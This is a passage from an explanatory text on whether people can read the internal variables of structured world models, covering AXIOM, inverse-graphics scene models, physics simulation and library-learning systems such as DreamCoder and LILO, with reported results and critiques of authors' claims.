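Albarracin and colleagues claimed that people have direct access to an active-inference agent's beliefs. All of them listed an affiliation with VERSES, a company that developed active-inference software. They also proposed adding a higher level that takes the lower level's inferences as its observations, so that the agent could report on its own attention and reasoning. Such a report would itself be an inference, so it could be wrong in the same ways as the agent's other beliefs.

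The lawn example supports part of the claim. A person who inspected the agent would learn that it was certain about the sprinkler, which is useful to know even though the certainty is mistaken. To find out why it was mistaken, they would also need to understand the shortcut in the inference.

Active-inference researchers have usually designed each model for one task, so its factors have labels. An agent that builds much of its own model from pixels is a better test of transparency.

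### AXIOM's four mixture models

*AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele et al., 2025) describes such an agent, also from VERSES, that learns to play simple video games without a neural network. In June 2026 VERSES announced that it was discontinuing its AI operations (VERSES AI, 2026), but this doesn't affect whether people can read the models it built.

AXIOM's world model consists of four mixture models, each a set of components like the wet and dry components of the moisture sensor:

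| Mixture model | What one component describes | Maximum components |
|---|---|---|
| Slot | an object in the picture, with its position, colour and extent | 32 |
| Identity | a type of object, with a typical colour and extent | 32 |
| Transition | a way of moving, such as free flight | 500 |
| Recurrent | a situation, and the motion and reward that go with it | 5,000 |

In the game Impact, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. AXIOM's slot model sorts the 33,600 pixels of a frame into objects, including the ball. The identity model assigns the ball to a type, so that AXIOM can apply what it has learned about that type. The recurrent model then finds the situation that best matches the ball's position, speed and type, the nearest other object, and the player's action. If the ball has just reached the paddle, that situation might predict an upward motion. The transition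 model calculates the motion by multiplying the numbers that describe the ball by a matrix and adding a constant.

All four models start small and grow. When a new observation arrives, AXIOM checks how well the best existing component explains it. If the fit is below a threshold, AXIOM creates a component centred on the new observation, unless the model already has the maximum number of components.

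If the recurrent model only added components, it would end up with a separate one for nearly every event. To prevent this, AXIOM tries merging pairs of similar recurrent components every 500 frames. It keeps a merger if the combined component predicts rewards and motions at least as well on data that the model generates. A ball that falls past the paddle in three places may at first produce three components, each predicting a penalty at one spot. Merging them gives a single component that covers the bottom of the screen, including places where the ball has never fallen.

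These rules affect how long a reader's notes stay valid. Transition components never change after AXIOM creates them, so a reader who works out that component 12 means "moving left" can rely on that. Recurrent components can merge every 500 frames, so a note about one of them may become outdated.

### Ten games

Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two neural networks on ten games that they had made for the purpose. DreamerV3 learns a world model, while BBF learns which actions pay off without one. Each system played 10,000 steps of each game, starting afresh with ten different random seeds. These are the average total rewards on four of the games, with standard deviations:

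| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 |
| Impact | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 |
| Drive | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 |
| Cross | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 |

The paper summarises AXIOM's results as "higher, or on par" in every game, but the scores don't support this. AXIOM had the highest average in six games and tied with one of the networks for first place in two, but it came last on Drive and Cross. Some of the gaps in those two games are small enough to count as ties, but DreamerV3's lead on Cross and BBF's lead on Drive are too large.

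AXIOM still learned much faster than the networks on several games. On Hunt, BBF needed 100,000 steps to match what AXIOM achieved in 10,000, and DreamerV3 had made no measurable progress by then. But the games suited AXIOM's assumptions, because the objects were simple, single-coloured shapes that moved smoothly and rarely interacted.

AXIOM was also much smaller, with between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters depending on the game, compared with 6.47 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. But even the smallest version would take a person about two and a half working years to inspect at a minute per parameter. It makes more sense to read whole components, since a single component can have many parameters. AXIOM can have at most 5,564 components, which would take just over two working weeks at a minute each.

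### Reading AXIOM

AXIOM describes each object with ten numbers: two for position, three for colour, two for velocity, two for width and height, and one that counts how long the object has been out of sight. It explains the object's pixels with a bell curve. One matrix maps the position and colour to the curve's centre, and another maps the width and height to its spread. Heins and colleagues wrote both matrices by hand, and AXIOM can't change them.

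This is why people can read those numbers. Unlike the loadings in factor analysis, AXIOM's matrices can't rotate to suit a different set of variables. If the number for redness started to track something else, the model would predict the wrong colours. AXIOM's builders therefore supply the variables of position, colour and extent, although AXIOM works out their values from the pixels.

The grounding is limited by how well the designers described an object. A square and a circle of the same width and height have the same extent, so AXIOM barely distinguishes them. When the researchers replaced the squares in the games with circles and triangles, AXIOM still played well. The slot model might also need two slots for a red-and-white ball, and a reader would then see two objects instead of one.

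The types, motions and situations are learned variables, which AXIOM labels only with numbers. A type is fairly easy to name, since a person can look up its colour and extent, but a situation is harder. Each recurrent component has a bell curve over seven numbers, covering position, velocity, time out of sight and the distance to the nearest object in two directions. It also has probabilities for six categories, including the action, the reward and the next motion.

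Heins and colleagues interpreted these components by plotting them on the game screen. For Impact, they coloured components that predicted a reward green and those that predicted a penalty red. A red patch appeared at the bottom, where the player misses the ball. The plot is easy to understand, but it shows only the two numbers for position, so two components that overlap on the screen could describe balls moving in opposite directions.

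The plots did help to explain a failure. In Cross, the player must cross eight lanes of traffic. AXIOM did badly partly because it merged all the safe upward moves into one familiar situation. Collisions with different cars then carried a larger expected reward for information, so the agent kept walking into them. Turning off merging improved the score from −68 to −34. Turning off the reward for information instead raised it to −7, the best result on that game, because the agent stopped trying to cross after a few collisions. Heins and colleagues could see these differences in the plotted components. This is good evidence of traceability, although the people reading the plots had built both the agent and the game.

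The researchers also edited the model by hand. Halfway through training, they changed the colour of everything on the screen. AXIOM usually classified the recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved. When the researchers set it to ignore colour when identifying an object's type, the colour change didn't affect its play in Explode, a game about catching bombs. The edit didn't help in Hunt or Fruits, where some helpful and harmful objects have the same shape.

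The researchers could make this edit because they had chosen which three numbers would hold the colour. To edit a learned component, they would first have had to work out what it meant. They didn't test whether anyone outside the project could do this.

Predicting AXIOM's next move is much harder than reading its description of the screen. To choose one action, AXIOM simulates 512 plans three times each, and each plan is 32 steps long. It therefore has to predict every moving object at each of 49,152 simulated steps. A reader can watch any of these simulations as moving coloured shapes, but nobody could do the whole calculation by hand.

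### Building a hierarchy of patterns

AXIOM's objects have no parts, and its rules use only the present moment and the nearest neighbour. Renormalising generative models, which Karl Friston and colleagues introduced in 2024, cover larger areas and longer periods by stacking small models. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) reports that models of this kind have generated video and jazz without a neural network.

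The learning algorithm builds the stack from the bottom:

1. It groups variables that carry information about one another. At the lowest level, these may be pixels.
2. It numbers the patterns that appear in each group. If a pair of pixels shows (0,0), (0,1), (0,1) and (1,1) in turn, the group's states are 1, 2, 2 and 3.
3. It records which state follows which. State 1 leads only to state 2, but state 2 has led both to itself and to state 3. The model needs two transition rules to cover this, and it calls each rule a path.
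4. It passes the state and path numbers up as data for the next level, where it starts again with step 1.

A state at any level is thus a pattern of patterns, which a reader can trace down to the pixels. Suppose every group has four members and each level takes in two steps of the level below. A state at the fifth level then describes 1,024 pixels over 16 frames, and a person could play it as a short clip. They might recognise a ball bouncing off a paddle, but the state's only label in the model would be something like "state 212".

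The list of states contains only patterns that appeared while the algorithm was building the model. If the pair of pixels later shows (1,0), the model doesn't automatically add a fourth state. It has to represent the new pattern with its three existing states, so a reader who unfolds the state will see a pattern that isn't on the screen.

### Equations and code

People who want to follow how these models reach their conclusions face another difficulty. Zaghw and colleagues, who include Friston and Da Costa, rebuilt the framework because the published account was compact and the original software left many details implicit. They found several places where the published equations and the reference code differ:

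| | Equations | Reference code |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain probabilities | average the logarithms | take the logarithm of the average |
| Later observations | can change beliefs about earlier states | have no effect, unless an optional replay step is on |
| Choice of structure | compare alternatives | build one structure directly |
| Summaries passed up while building | can express uncertainty | usually name one definite state |

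The first difference can change how strongly a piece of evidence counts. If an agent thinks a probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, averaging the logarithms amounts to using 0.3, while taking the logarithm of the average amounts to using 0.5. The two methods give nearly the same result once the agent has seen plenty of data.

The last difference matters more to someone reading the finished hierarchy. If a blurry pattern is only slightly more like state 1 than state 2, the code passes "state 1" to the level above without indicating that the two were nearly tied. Albarracin and colleagues argued that active inference has an advantage over conventional AI because it represents its own uncertainty, but the code here discards some of that information.

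The *AXIOM* paper also has a mismatch between its planning equation, which subtracts the expected information from the expected reward, and its pseudocode, which adds the two. The agent's behaviour fits the pseudocode. Someone relying on the equation would expect AXIOM to avoid informative collisions in Cross, but it sought them out.

Zaghw and colleagues translated the original MATLAB code into Python and compared the two versions step by step on demonstrations that included a simulated drone and a game like Pong. The results matched within small tolerances in all their tests. But when the Python version did its own grouping for the Pong-like game, it reproduced only 51 of the 58 groups, although the agent's behaviour stayed the same. Two people could therefore run the same method on the same game and have different variables to interpret. Zaghw and colleagues say their tests show that the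 translation is faithful to the original code, but don't validate the framework.

The code is public, so anyone can check what it does, and the new account makes that easier. But this makes only the algorithm transparent, as publishing a neural network's training code would, and readers still can't learn from it what an individual state, such as state 212, stands for.

### What the designers still supply

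Heins and colleagues say the main limitation of AXIOM is that they engineered its basic assumptions about objects instead of having the agent discover them. They hope future methods will infer such assumptions from data, so that the approach can work in games like Minecraft. In their tests, supplying more knowledge usually helped. When they fixed the distance at which objects interact and tuned it by hand, AXIOM scored higher than the standard version in nine of the ten games.

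Da Costa and colleagues say the "core outstanding challenge" is learning a model's structure and parameters together at scale. The existing method grows both bit by bit, as AXIOM does, but works only at limited scale. In the robotics and behavioural studies they cite as evidence for their approach, people wrote the model's structure by hand. They propose fixing most of the structure in advance and searching over only four settings: how far the model extends in time, how many levels it has, how many independent factors it separates, and how much memory of past motion it keeps.

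The builders' list of current capabilities marks interpretability as achieved, structure learning and scaling as partial, and safety demonstrations as future work. They base the claim of interpretability on the models' sparse connections and clear hierarchy, not on tests of whether people can read the models. The claim also depends on structure learning and scaling, which are still partial. AXIOM describes an object as one patch of colour with a width and a height, which doesn't fit the steam, tablecloth and pile of cutlery in a cluttered kitchen. If a model had to learn a better description itself, it would no longer have the hand-written matrices that people use to interpret its numbers.

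## Do hand-built renderers keep scene models readable?

People can read AXIOM's descriptions of objects because its designers wrote the matrices that turn a position, a colour and a size into a patch of pixels. A renderer, the part of a graphics program that draws a scene from its description, does the same job in three dimensions. Its programmers have already worked out how shape, rotation, distance and light affect an image. A vision system with a renderer inside its generative model can therefore describe a cluttered table in terms familiar to anyone who has used 3D software.

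Such a system works by analysis by synthesis, which researchers also call inverse graphics:

1. Propose a scene, such as a mug on a table with its handle to the left.
2. Render it.
3. Compare the result with the real image.
4. Revise the scene and repeat.

Write o for the identity of the object, φ for its pose (its position and rotation), ℓ for the lighting and I for the image. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood:

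p(o, φ, ℓ | I) ∝ p(o) × p(φ | o) × p(ℓ) × p(I | render(o, φ, ℓ))

The last factor is high when the rendered picture is close to the real one.

Suppose the object is a mug, the lighting is known, and the handle is hidden from the camera. The handle could point slightly left or slightly right behind the mug, and both poses render to exactly the same picture.

| Handle | Prior | Relative likelihood | Posterior |
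|---|---|---|---|
| in view | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| behind, to the left | 0.12 | 1 | 0.6 |
| behind, to the right | 0.08 | 1 | 0.4 |

The image rules out the first row but doesn't distinguish between the other two, so they keep their prior odds of 3 to 2. Anyone who looks at the posterior can see that the handle's position is still uncertain, and a robot could use the same numbers to decide to look from another side.

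### From faces to tabletops

*Approximate Bayesian Image Interpretation using Generative Probabilistic Graphics Programs* (Mansinghka, Kulkarni and Perov, 2013) showed that programs with under 20 lines of probabilistic code could interpret some real images this way. *Picture* (Kulkarni, Kohli and colleagues, 2015) extended the approach to faces, human bodies and symmetrical objects such as bottles. On about 50 photographs, many showing people sitting down and partly out of view, the body program located heads, arms and feet more accurately on average than an existing detector. It failed mostly on the arms. The object program recovered shapes more accurately than a general method called SIRFS, although SIRFS was solving a harder problem with weaker assumptions about shape.

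The face program mixes readable variables with unreadable ones. It has two numbers for the camera and two for the light, so a reader can see where the light is. It also has 792 coefficients, 99 for the shape and 99 for the texture of each of four parts of the face, such as the nose. Each coefficient stands for a way in which laser-scanned faces differed, and none has a name, so a reader can't look up how wide the nose is. Because the coefficients follow identical bell curves, one could also rotate them, like the factors in factor analysis, and get another set that generates the same range of faces.

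*3DP3*, by Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2021), describes whole tabletops. It uses depth images, which record the distance to the surface at each pixel. The system learns each object's shape from five images, as a grid of small cubes with a probability that each one is filled. It arranges the objects in a tree called a scene graph, where a link from a box to a clamp means that the clamp lies flat on the box. Five objects allow 1,296 trees, and the system searches for probable ones. The table gives the share of real images in which it placed an object to within half a centimetre, compared with a version that ignored contact and with a neural network called DenseFusion:

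| Object | 3DP3 | Without contact | DenseFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Scissors | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Large clamp | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Mug | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Tuna can | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

3DP3 did better than DenseFusion on most of the 21 objects, but the test supplied the number and types of objects, and on these images 3DP3 started from DenseFusion's estimates. It was also about 20 times slower, and its scenes could contain solid objects that overlapped.

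*Bayes3D* (Gothoskar, Ghavami and colleagues, 2023) made inference much faster by rendering 2,048 candidate scenes at once. It assumes that every object stands directly on the table. It describes each object by its type, which of six faces is down, two coordinates and an angle, so three objects need only fifteen entries. It adds objects one at a time and treats any points it can't yet explain as outliers.

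In one test, using the mug with the hidden handle, Bayes3D estimated the probabilities of different angles better than a convolutional network trained on far more data. The network had about 7 million parameters and took up 27.9 megabytes, while the Bayes3D model took up 16 kilobytes. The comparison favours Bayes3D in one respect, because the network had to learn how turning a mug changes its image, whereas Bayes3D got this from the renderer.

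### Why "rotation" means rotation

In a renderer, fixed code uses the rotation variable to turn the object. If inference used this variable to record something else, such as colour, the rendered mug would point the wrong way and no longer match the image. The same goes for depth, which determines how large an object looks and what it hides. Wentworth's argument that the mathematics never uses a node's name still holds, and one could rename "rotation" as k3. But a person could find out what k3 does by changing it and watching the mug turn, or by reading the renderer's code.

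Several values of a variable may still fit the same image. *Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs* (2022) writes down the posterior over light and colour given an image, and notes that many scenes can produce the same image. For example, a white mug that reflects 80% of the light from a lamp at half power is as bright as a grey mug that reflects 40% of the light from the same lamp at full power. This is a milder problem than rotation in factor analysis, because "light" and "colour" have fixed roles and only their values are uncertain.

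A greater danger is that the renderer leaves something out. If it can't draw shadows, the best match to a shadow on the table may be a patch of dark paint. The colour variable then tracks the shadow instead of the table's colour. Picture includes variables that blur the rendering or loosen its comparison with the image, partly to absorb such mismatches. These variables make inference more robust, but they can also hide the renderer's errors from a reader.

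A reader can at least compare the rendered scene with the photograph. Like RCN's backtrace, this comparison lets people check an interpretation without following the inference that produced it.

### Adding a physics engine

A renderer describes only what a scene looks like now. To predict what happens next, a world model can use a physics engine, the software that works out how objects fall and collide in a video game. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* that people have something similar in their heads. They showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks and asked whether each would fall. Their model ran a physics engine repeatedly, each time with the blocks in slightly different positions and sometimes with a light push, and averaged the results.

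The noisy model's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.64 for a single exact simulation. One delicately balanced tower would have stood, but both the people and the noisy model predicted that it would fall.

This is some of the best evidence that people could predict a world model without running it. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* notes that scientists still disagree about how far people rely on mental simulation, but a reader's predictions are useful however the reader makes them. Caution is still warranted because Battaglia and colleagues chose the noise level that best fitted people's answers, and because averaging hides individual mistakes. People's yes-or-no answers matched the exact simulation only 66% of the time, so they would be worse at predicting an engine more accurate than they are.

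The model also received the blocks' positions, with noise added, instead of inferring them from pictures. By contrast, *Galileo* (Wu, Yildirim and colleagues, 2015) used a physics engine to infer mass, friction and shape from real videos.

A recent system applies the idea to robots. Hu, Chandirasekar and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction*, simulate a copy of the robot's table in which each object has a range of possible values for properties such as mass and friction. Before the robot puts something down, the system tries each candidate spot with four random sets of values and counts how often the arrangement collapses. These are the failure rates when a simulated robot carried out the choice:

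| Basis for choosing the spot | Tipping | Sliding |
|---|---|---|
| One best guess for each property | 25.8% | 16.2% |
| Four random sets of values | 18.3% | 11.7% |
| Shape only, allowing for placement error | 0.3% | 32.9% |

Sampling helped prevent both tipping and sliding, but a simple geometric safety margin was far better at preventing tipping. The margin was useless against sliding, because shape gives no information about friction. In a further simulation, combining the two methods kept both kinds of failure below 3%.

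The variables have familiar names, so a reader can object that a friction of 0.60 is too high. But the names can mislead. When Hu and colleagues also varied each object's modelled centre of mass, tipping failures in one test fell from 40.5% to 16.8%. Most of that improvement remained when the objects' true centres of mass didn't vary, so the extra uncertainty served mainly as a safety margin. Someone who saw only the result might conclude that the objects were unevenly weighted.

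In the live system, a language model that accepts images estimates each property from a picture, though the researchers set the values themselves for the tests. The system doesn't yet revise its estimates after observing an object slide. So although the simulator defines exactly what friction does, the friction value for a particular cup may be only a guess.

Eight people tried an interface that coloured safe places blue and risky ones red. They completed 19 of 24 stacking tasks with it and 17 of 24 without it. The interface also nudged objects towards safer spots, so these results don't isolate the effect of reading the colours.

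### Language models that write the scene

In the systems discussed so far, researchers wrote the program and inference filled in the values. Language models can now write much of the program. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) described how to translate a sentence such as "there's at least two green cans" into a condition in a probabilistic program. The program then calls Blender, a 3D graphics package, to draw scenes that satisfy the condition.

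*Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning* (Yin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes Blender code to match a picture, inspects the result from several angles and edits the code. In one example, a basketball intersects a table, and the model compares heights of 0.8 and 0.7 and chooses 0.75. In a test of camera placement, repeating these steps cut GPT-4o's pixel error by almost 90% compared with a single attempt. Yin and colleagues say the models' spatial perception still limits the results.

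*Thinking in Blender* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into stages. Claude Opus 4.7 first lists the visible objects and their parts, then builds each from simple solids and gives it a stable name. Separate stages refine the shapes, materials, arrangement and lighting, so a person who finds a mistake can look for the stage that introduced it. On two sets of images, this method beat the one by Yin and colleagues on five of six measures of similarity. Its results were still far from exact, and its score on one set corresponds to a typical pixel error of about a fifth of the full brightness range.

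The code is easy to read, but it can present a guess as fact. In one picture, a basket's contents were mostly hidden. The basket held bread sticks, but the finished scene contained round loaves, which He and colleagues point out fit the visible outline equally well. A Bayesian model that included both kinds of bread would have divided its probability between them, as with the mug's handle. This system samples four rough scenes at the start but continues with only one, so the reader gets a single definite answer. A better language model would match the visible pixels more closely, but it still couldn't determine from the picture which bread was hidden.

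### What a renderer can't settle

Bayes3D can recognise only objects in its library. From the front, a tumbler may look exactly like the mug with its handle hidden. If the library contains the mug but no tumbler, the system may treat the handle as certain and only its position as uncertain. The posterior covers only scenes that the model can represent, so it can't include the possibility that the right object is missing from the library. A reader could sometimes infer that something is missing from points left over as outliers, but a tumbler that looked like the mug would leave none.

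3DP3 and Bayes3D compare depth images, so their scores don't distinguish a china mug from a paper cup of the same shape. Both also treat objects as rigid. The engine that Battaglia et al. used doesn't handle cloth or liquids, although others do. He et al. took a cushion from one of their reconstructed scenes and simulated dropping a ball on it, and the cushion deformed. But a photograph of a cushion at rest doesn't determine how stiff it is, so a realistic-looking dent is weak evidence that the simulated stiffness is right.

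Facts about people are even harder to define through a renderer. Two scenes that differ only in whether the mug belongs to Ana or to Ben render identically, so the image leaves the prior odds unchanged, as it did for the hidden handle. A model could connect ownership to the image indirectly by assuming, for instance, that people leave mugs on their own desks. But then the meaning of "belongs to Ana" comes from that assumption about people rather than from the renderer. The same is true of a promise, a debt or a reason for leaving the room.

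Even for physical objects, a system may not need a full scene model. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) argues that inverse graphics is often unnecessary for both computer and biological vision, and that people seem to do it approximately and as needed. A robot that only has to avoid the mug doesn't need to know its material or the direction of the light. Designers who want a readable scene may therefore have to model detail that the task doesn't require.

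### Meshes, radiance fields and splats

Many newer systems keep a renderer but learn the scene in a form that nobody designed for people to read. The most familiar form is a mesh, a list of points joined into small flat faces. A person can view a mesh from any side, but a learned mesh of a mug may have thousands of points and no variable for the handle.

A radiance field goes further. In the original version, a neural network takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. The renderer adds up the colours along the line of sight behind each pixel. "Position" is still a supplied variable because it is an input to the network, but the shape of the mug is spread across the network's weights.

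Gaussian splatting replaces the network with many blurry coloured blobs, each with its own position, extent, opacity and colour, so every number has a clear role in drawing the picture. But no blob stands for the mug, and nothing in the basic method marks where the mug ends and the table begins. People can therefore view the scene as easily as a photograph, but they can't look up which objects are in it. The colours also usually include the effect of the light, so the white mug under the dim lamp and the grey one under the bright lamp could have the same numbers.

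He et al. list several methods that recover part of this structure by separating objects, or by splitting materials from lighting. Another option is to put learned shapes inside a readable program. When the system by Yin et al. fills a room, it uses meshes from a separate neural network, but the code still records what each object is and where it goes. In a test by He et al., one of these meshes was a cartoon-like figure with a second face on the back of its head. A person could have found that mistake only by turning the figure round, not by reading the code or comparing the front view with the original picture.

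## Can people read the programs and abstractions that a learner invents?

Scene programs are easy to read partly because human programmers wrote their basic commands, such as the one that makes a cylinder. Some learners invent new commands as well as writing programs. These commands are still code, so a person can look up exactly what each one does, but nobody chose them with a human reader in mind.

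In program synthesis, the learner starts with some basic functions and a few examples, such as "Alan Turing" → "A.T.", and looks for a program that turns every input into the right output. A program that simply stored the examples would fit them perfectly but fail on "Grace Hopper". Learners therefore favour short programs, usually through a prior. Each function has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of all the functions in a program gives the program's prior probability. Bayes' rule then says

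log p(program | examples) = log p(examples | program) + log p(program) + a constant

If the examples are exact, the first term on the right is 0 for a program that fits them all and minus infinity for any other. The best program is then the one with the highest prior among those that fit, and it is usually short.

### Storing what repeats

Library learning adds a second stage. After solving some tasks, the learner looks for code that its solutions have in common, stores it as a new function, and rewrites the solutions to use that function. It then tackles harder tasks with the larger library and repeats the process. A common rule is to choose the function that minimises

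length of the new function + total length of the rewritten programs

Suppose eight programs have 12 symbols each, or 96 in total. A new function takes 10 symbols to define and shortens each program to 4. The total is now 10 + 8 × 4 = 42, which is 54 fewer than before. If only one program could use the function, the total would rise from 12 to 14, so the learner wouldn't store it.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the function matches a human concept. If eight recipes told the cook to heat the oven and then wash the spinach, the learner would store the pair as one function, although no cook has a word for it. There is still some reason to expect overlap between learned functions and human concepts, since people also tend to coin words for things they mention often.

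### Characters, lists and physical laws

Bayesian Program Learning, Lake and colleagues' model of handwritten characters, describes each character with a program that lists the strokes, the short pen movements that make up each stroke, and where each stroke attaches to earlier ones. The designers chose these three kinds of component, and the model learned from people's drawings which pen movements are common. The learned movements have no names, but a reader can play the program back and watch the character appear stroke by stroke.

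DreamCoder, a system by Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, invents functions for many kinds of task. It repeats a cycle of three phases:

1. **Wake.** A neural network suggests which functions are likely to help with each task. The system tries programs in order of probability and keeps up to five solutions per task.
2. **Abstraction.** It rewrites the solutions in equivalent forms, looks for shared pieces, and stores those that compress the solutions best.
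3. **Dreaming.** It writes random programs with the new library, turns them into practice problems, and trains the neural network on these and on the tasks it has already solved.

Rewriting programs can reveal an idea that two solutions share even when they have no obvious code in common. For example, DreamCoder solved one task by doubling every number in a list and another by subtracting one from every number. Together, the two programs had about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings, which the system stored compactly enough to search in minutes. It found `map`, the standard function that applies an operation to each item in a list.

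Later functions build on earlier ones. Here, in outline, is how DreamCoder learned to sort, with English descriptions in place of most of the code:

```
f1(test, xs) = keep the items of xs that pass the test
f2(xs)       = the largest item of xs         (uses f1)
f3(xs, n)    = the nth largest item of xs     (uses f1 and f2)
answer(xs)   = map(n → f3(xs, n + 1), range(length(xs)))
```

The last line contains five function calls, and someone who knows what f3 does can read it as "get the nth largest number, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on". The same program has 32 calls when written with only the original functions. Ellis and colleagues call that version "long and cryptic" and estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years. The library therefore helps the learner, and it also helps a reader who has already worked out what f3 does.

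DreamCoder rediscovered many functions that people already use. In one experiment, it started with arithmetic and list operations and received numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities listed on revision sheets. After eight cycles, it had learned 93% of these laws and identities. It also invented vector sums, inner products and a general inverse-square law, which it used for both gravitation and electrostatic force. In another experiment, it started with a few commands from the 1959 Lisp programming language and rebuilt the standard tools of functional programming in about five days on 64 processors. It also learned routines for polygons and spirals from drawings, and for arches and staircases from toy towers.

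These results show that compression can recover human concepts. But people have already written the laws on a revision sheet using vectors and inverse squares, so good compression is likely to recover those concepts. The researchers could also recognise `map` or an inner product because they knew it beforehand. They would have no such knowledge to help them read a library learned from data that nobody understands.

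Ellis and colleagues wrote that programs are "richly human-interpretable" by design. Three years later, Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), some of whom had also worked on DreamCoder, were more cautious. They wrote in *LILO* that deciphering DreamCoder's libraries can take expertise in both the subject and lambda calculus, the notation in which it writes functions. Deeper libraries are harder to read because each layer adds definitions to look up, but DreamCoder generally solved more tasks with them, with a correlation of 0.79 between depth and tasks solved.

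### Numbers, then names

*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022) presents Stitch, which searches for shared code 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder and finds libraries of similar quality. It starts with an empty pattern and adds one operation at a time, leaving gaps for the parts that vary. One such pattern is "add 3 to the difference between two numbers". Stitch steers the search towards patterns that save the most symbols. On its test collections, it took between 0.2 and 60 seconds.

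Stitch gains some of this speed by skipping DreamCoder's rewriting step. *AbstractBeam* (2024) points out that Stitch loses some compression when code with the same meaning is written differently, as with x + 1 and 1 + x. A reader might therefore find two stored functions that do the same thing. Stitch also gives its functions names like fn_42.

LILO, the system by Grand and colleagues, uses a language model to replace these names. A language model helps to solve the tasks, and Stitch then compresses the solutions. In a step called AutoDoc, a second language model receives each new function with examples of its use and generates a name and a description. When Stitch extracted the pattern "a or e or i or o or u" from text-editing programs, AutoDoc named it vowel_regex. It reused that name when describing later functions, such as one that replaces a consonant.

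Names made a measurable difference to the language model that was solving the tasks. These are the average percentages of test tasks solved:

| System | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76 | 89 | 32 |
| With a library of numbered functions | 53 | 86 | 21 |
| With a library of named functions | 63 | 88 | 21 |
| Language model and exhaustive search, no library | 77 | 96 | 38 |
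| Full LILO (named library and exhaustive search) | 77 | 97 | 49 |

The language model had trouble using the numbered functions, as a person might. Naming them recovered less than half of the lost performance on text editing and none of it on drawing. With exhaustive search added, the library made almost no difference except on drawing, where results varied widely between runs.

Some of AutoDoc's drawing documentation was vague or wrong. AutoDoc named two polygon functions after repeated moving and turning, without mentioning polygons, and said that the side length in one of them doubles when it stays constant. Because AutoDoc documents functions in order and refers back to earlier descriptions, one mistake can spread to later descriptions. Grand and colleagues suspect that errors like these explain why the names didn't help with drawing. They say that AutoDoc improves human readability,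 but their main experiments measured how well it helped programs solve tasks, not how well people understood the libraries.

### Do learners reuse their libraries?

A stored function saves a reader work only if it is used more than once, because otherwise it just moves code elsewhere. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined two systems in which language models build libraries for mathematics: LEGO-Prover, which stores formal lemmas, and TroVE, which stores Python functions. They found that reuse was extremely rare in both, and that the reported gains in accuracy seemed to come mainly from the models correcting their own mistakes and comparing several answers. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) looked at LEGO-Prover again and found no evidence that it reused its lemmas, either directly or by a looser measure that also counted partial use.

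Libraries built by compression do better, because the learner stores a function only if it shortens existing programs. Grand and colleagues also tested LILO's finished libraries on new tasks using exhaustive search alone, without a language model. With the library, the search solved 64% of text-editing tasks, up from 22% with the starting functions, and 41% of drawing tasks, up from 1%. Someone who works out what one of these functions does can therefore expect to see it again in other programs.

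### World models written as code

The same methods can produce a program that predicts what happens next. WorldCoder, an early system of this kind, has a language model write Python functions for an environment's state, the effects of actions and the rewards. The language model repairs the program when its predictions contradict what the agent has seen. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), planning with the finished program requires no further calls to the language model. A person can trace the code that makes the predictions.

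WorldCoder worked in simple grid worlds but struggled when one program had to describe everything in a larger environment. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, split the model into hundreds of small Python programs, called experts. One might state that touching a skull kills the player, and another that pressing left on a platform gives the player a horizontal speed of −2. The model combines their predictions by multiplication:

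p(next value) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × …

Each p is one expert's probability for that value, and each θ is a learned weight. Suppose the player presses left next to a wall. The first expert gives a speed of −2 a probability of 0.8 and gives 0 and 2 a probability of 0.1 each. The second, which accounts for walls, gives 0 a probability of 0.8 and the other speeds 0.1 each. If both weights are 1, the model gives −2 and 0 the same probability, 0.47. If the second expert's weight is 2, the probability of staying still rises to 0.88. A reader who understands both rules still needs the weights to know what the model will predict.

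Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, after a demonstration of under 1,000 frames and up to 3,000 steps of practice. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so −21 is the worst possible. In Montezuma's Revenge, a positive score means the agent reached the first key.

| Agent | Pong | Pong with three balls and three opponents | Montezuma's Revenge |
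|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12 | −14 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17 | −19 | 0 |
| Neural network, 100,000 steps | −21 | −19 | 0 |
| Neural network, 20 million steps | 17 | 1 | 0 |

PoE-World learned from far less data than the network but still lost at Pong. In a separate test on Montezuma's Revenge, its planner succeeded in five of nine attempts. On random frames from that game, PoE-World predicted the whole next observation correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder.

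PoE-World's program for Montezuma's Revenge was the better model, but it had more than 4,000 lines, while WorldCoder's had fewer than 100. The shorter program was easy to read because it left out most of the game. It had no limits on where the player could move, so the player could fly around the map, and it included a gun that doesn't exist in the game.

### Laws from a single life

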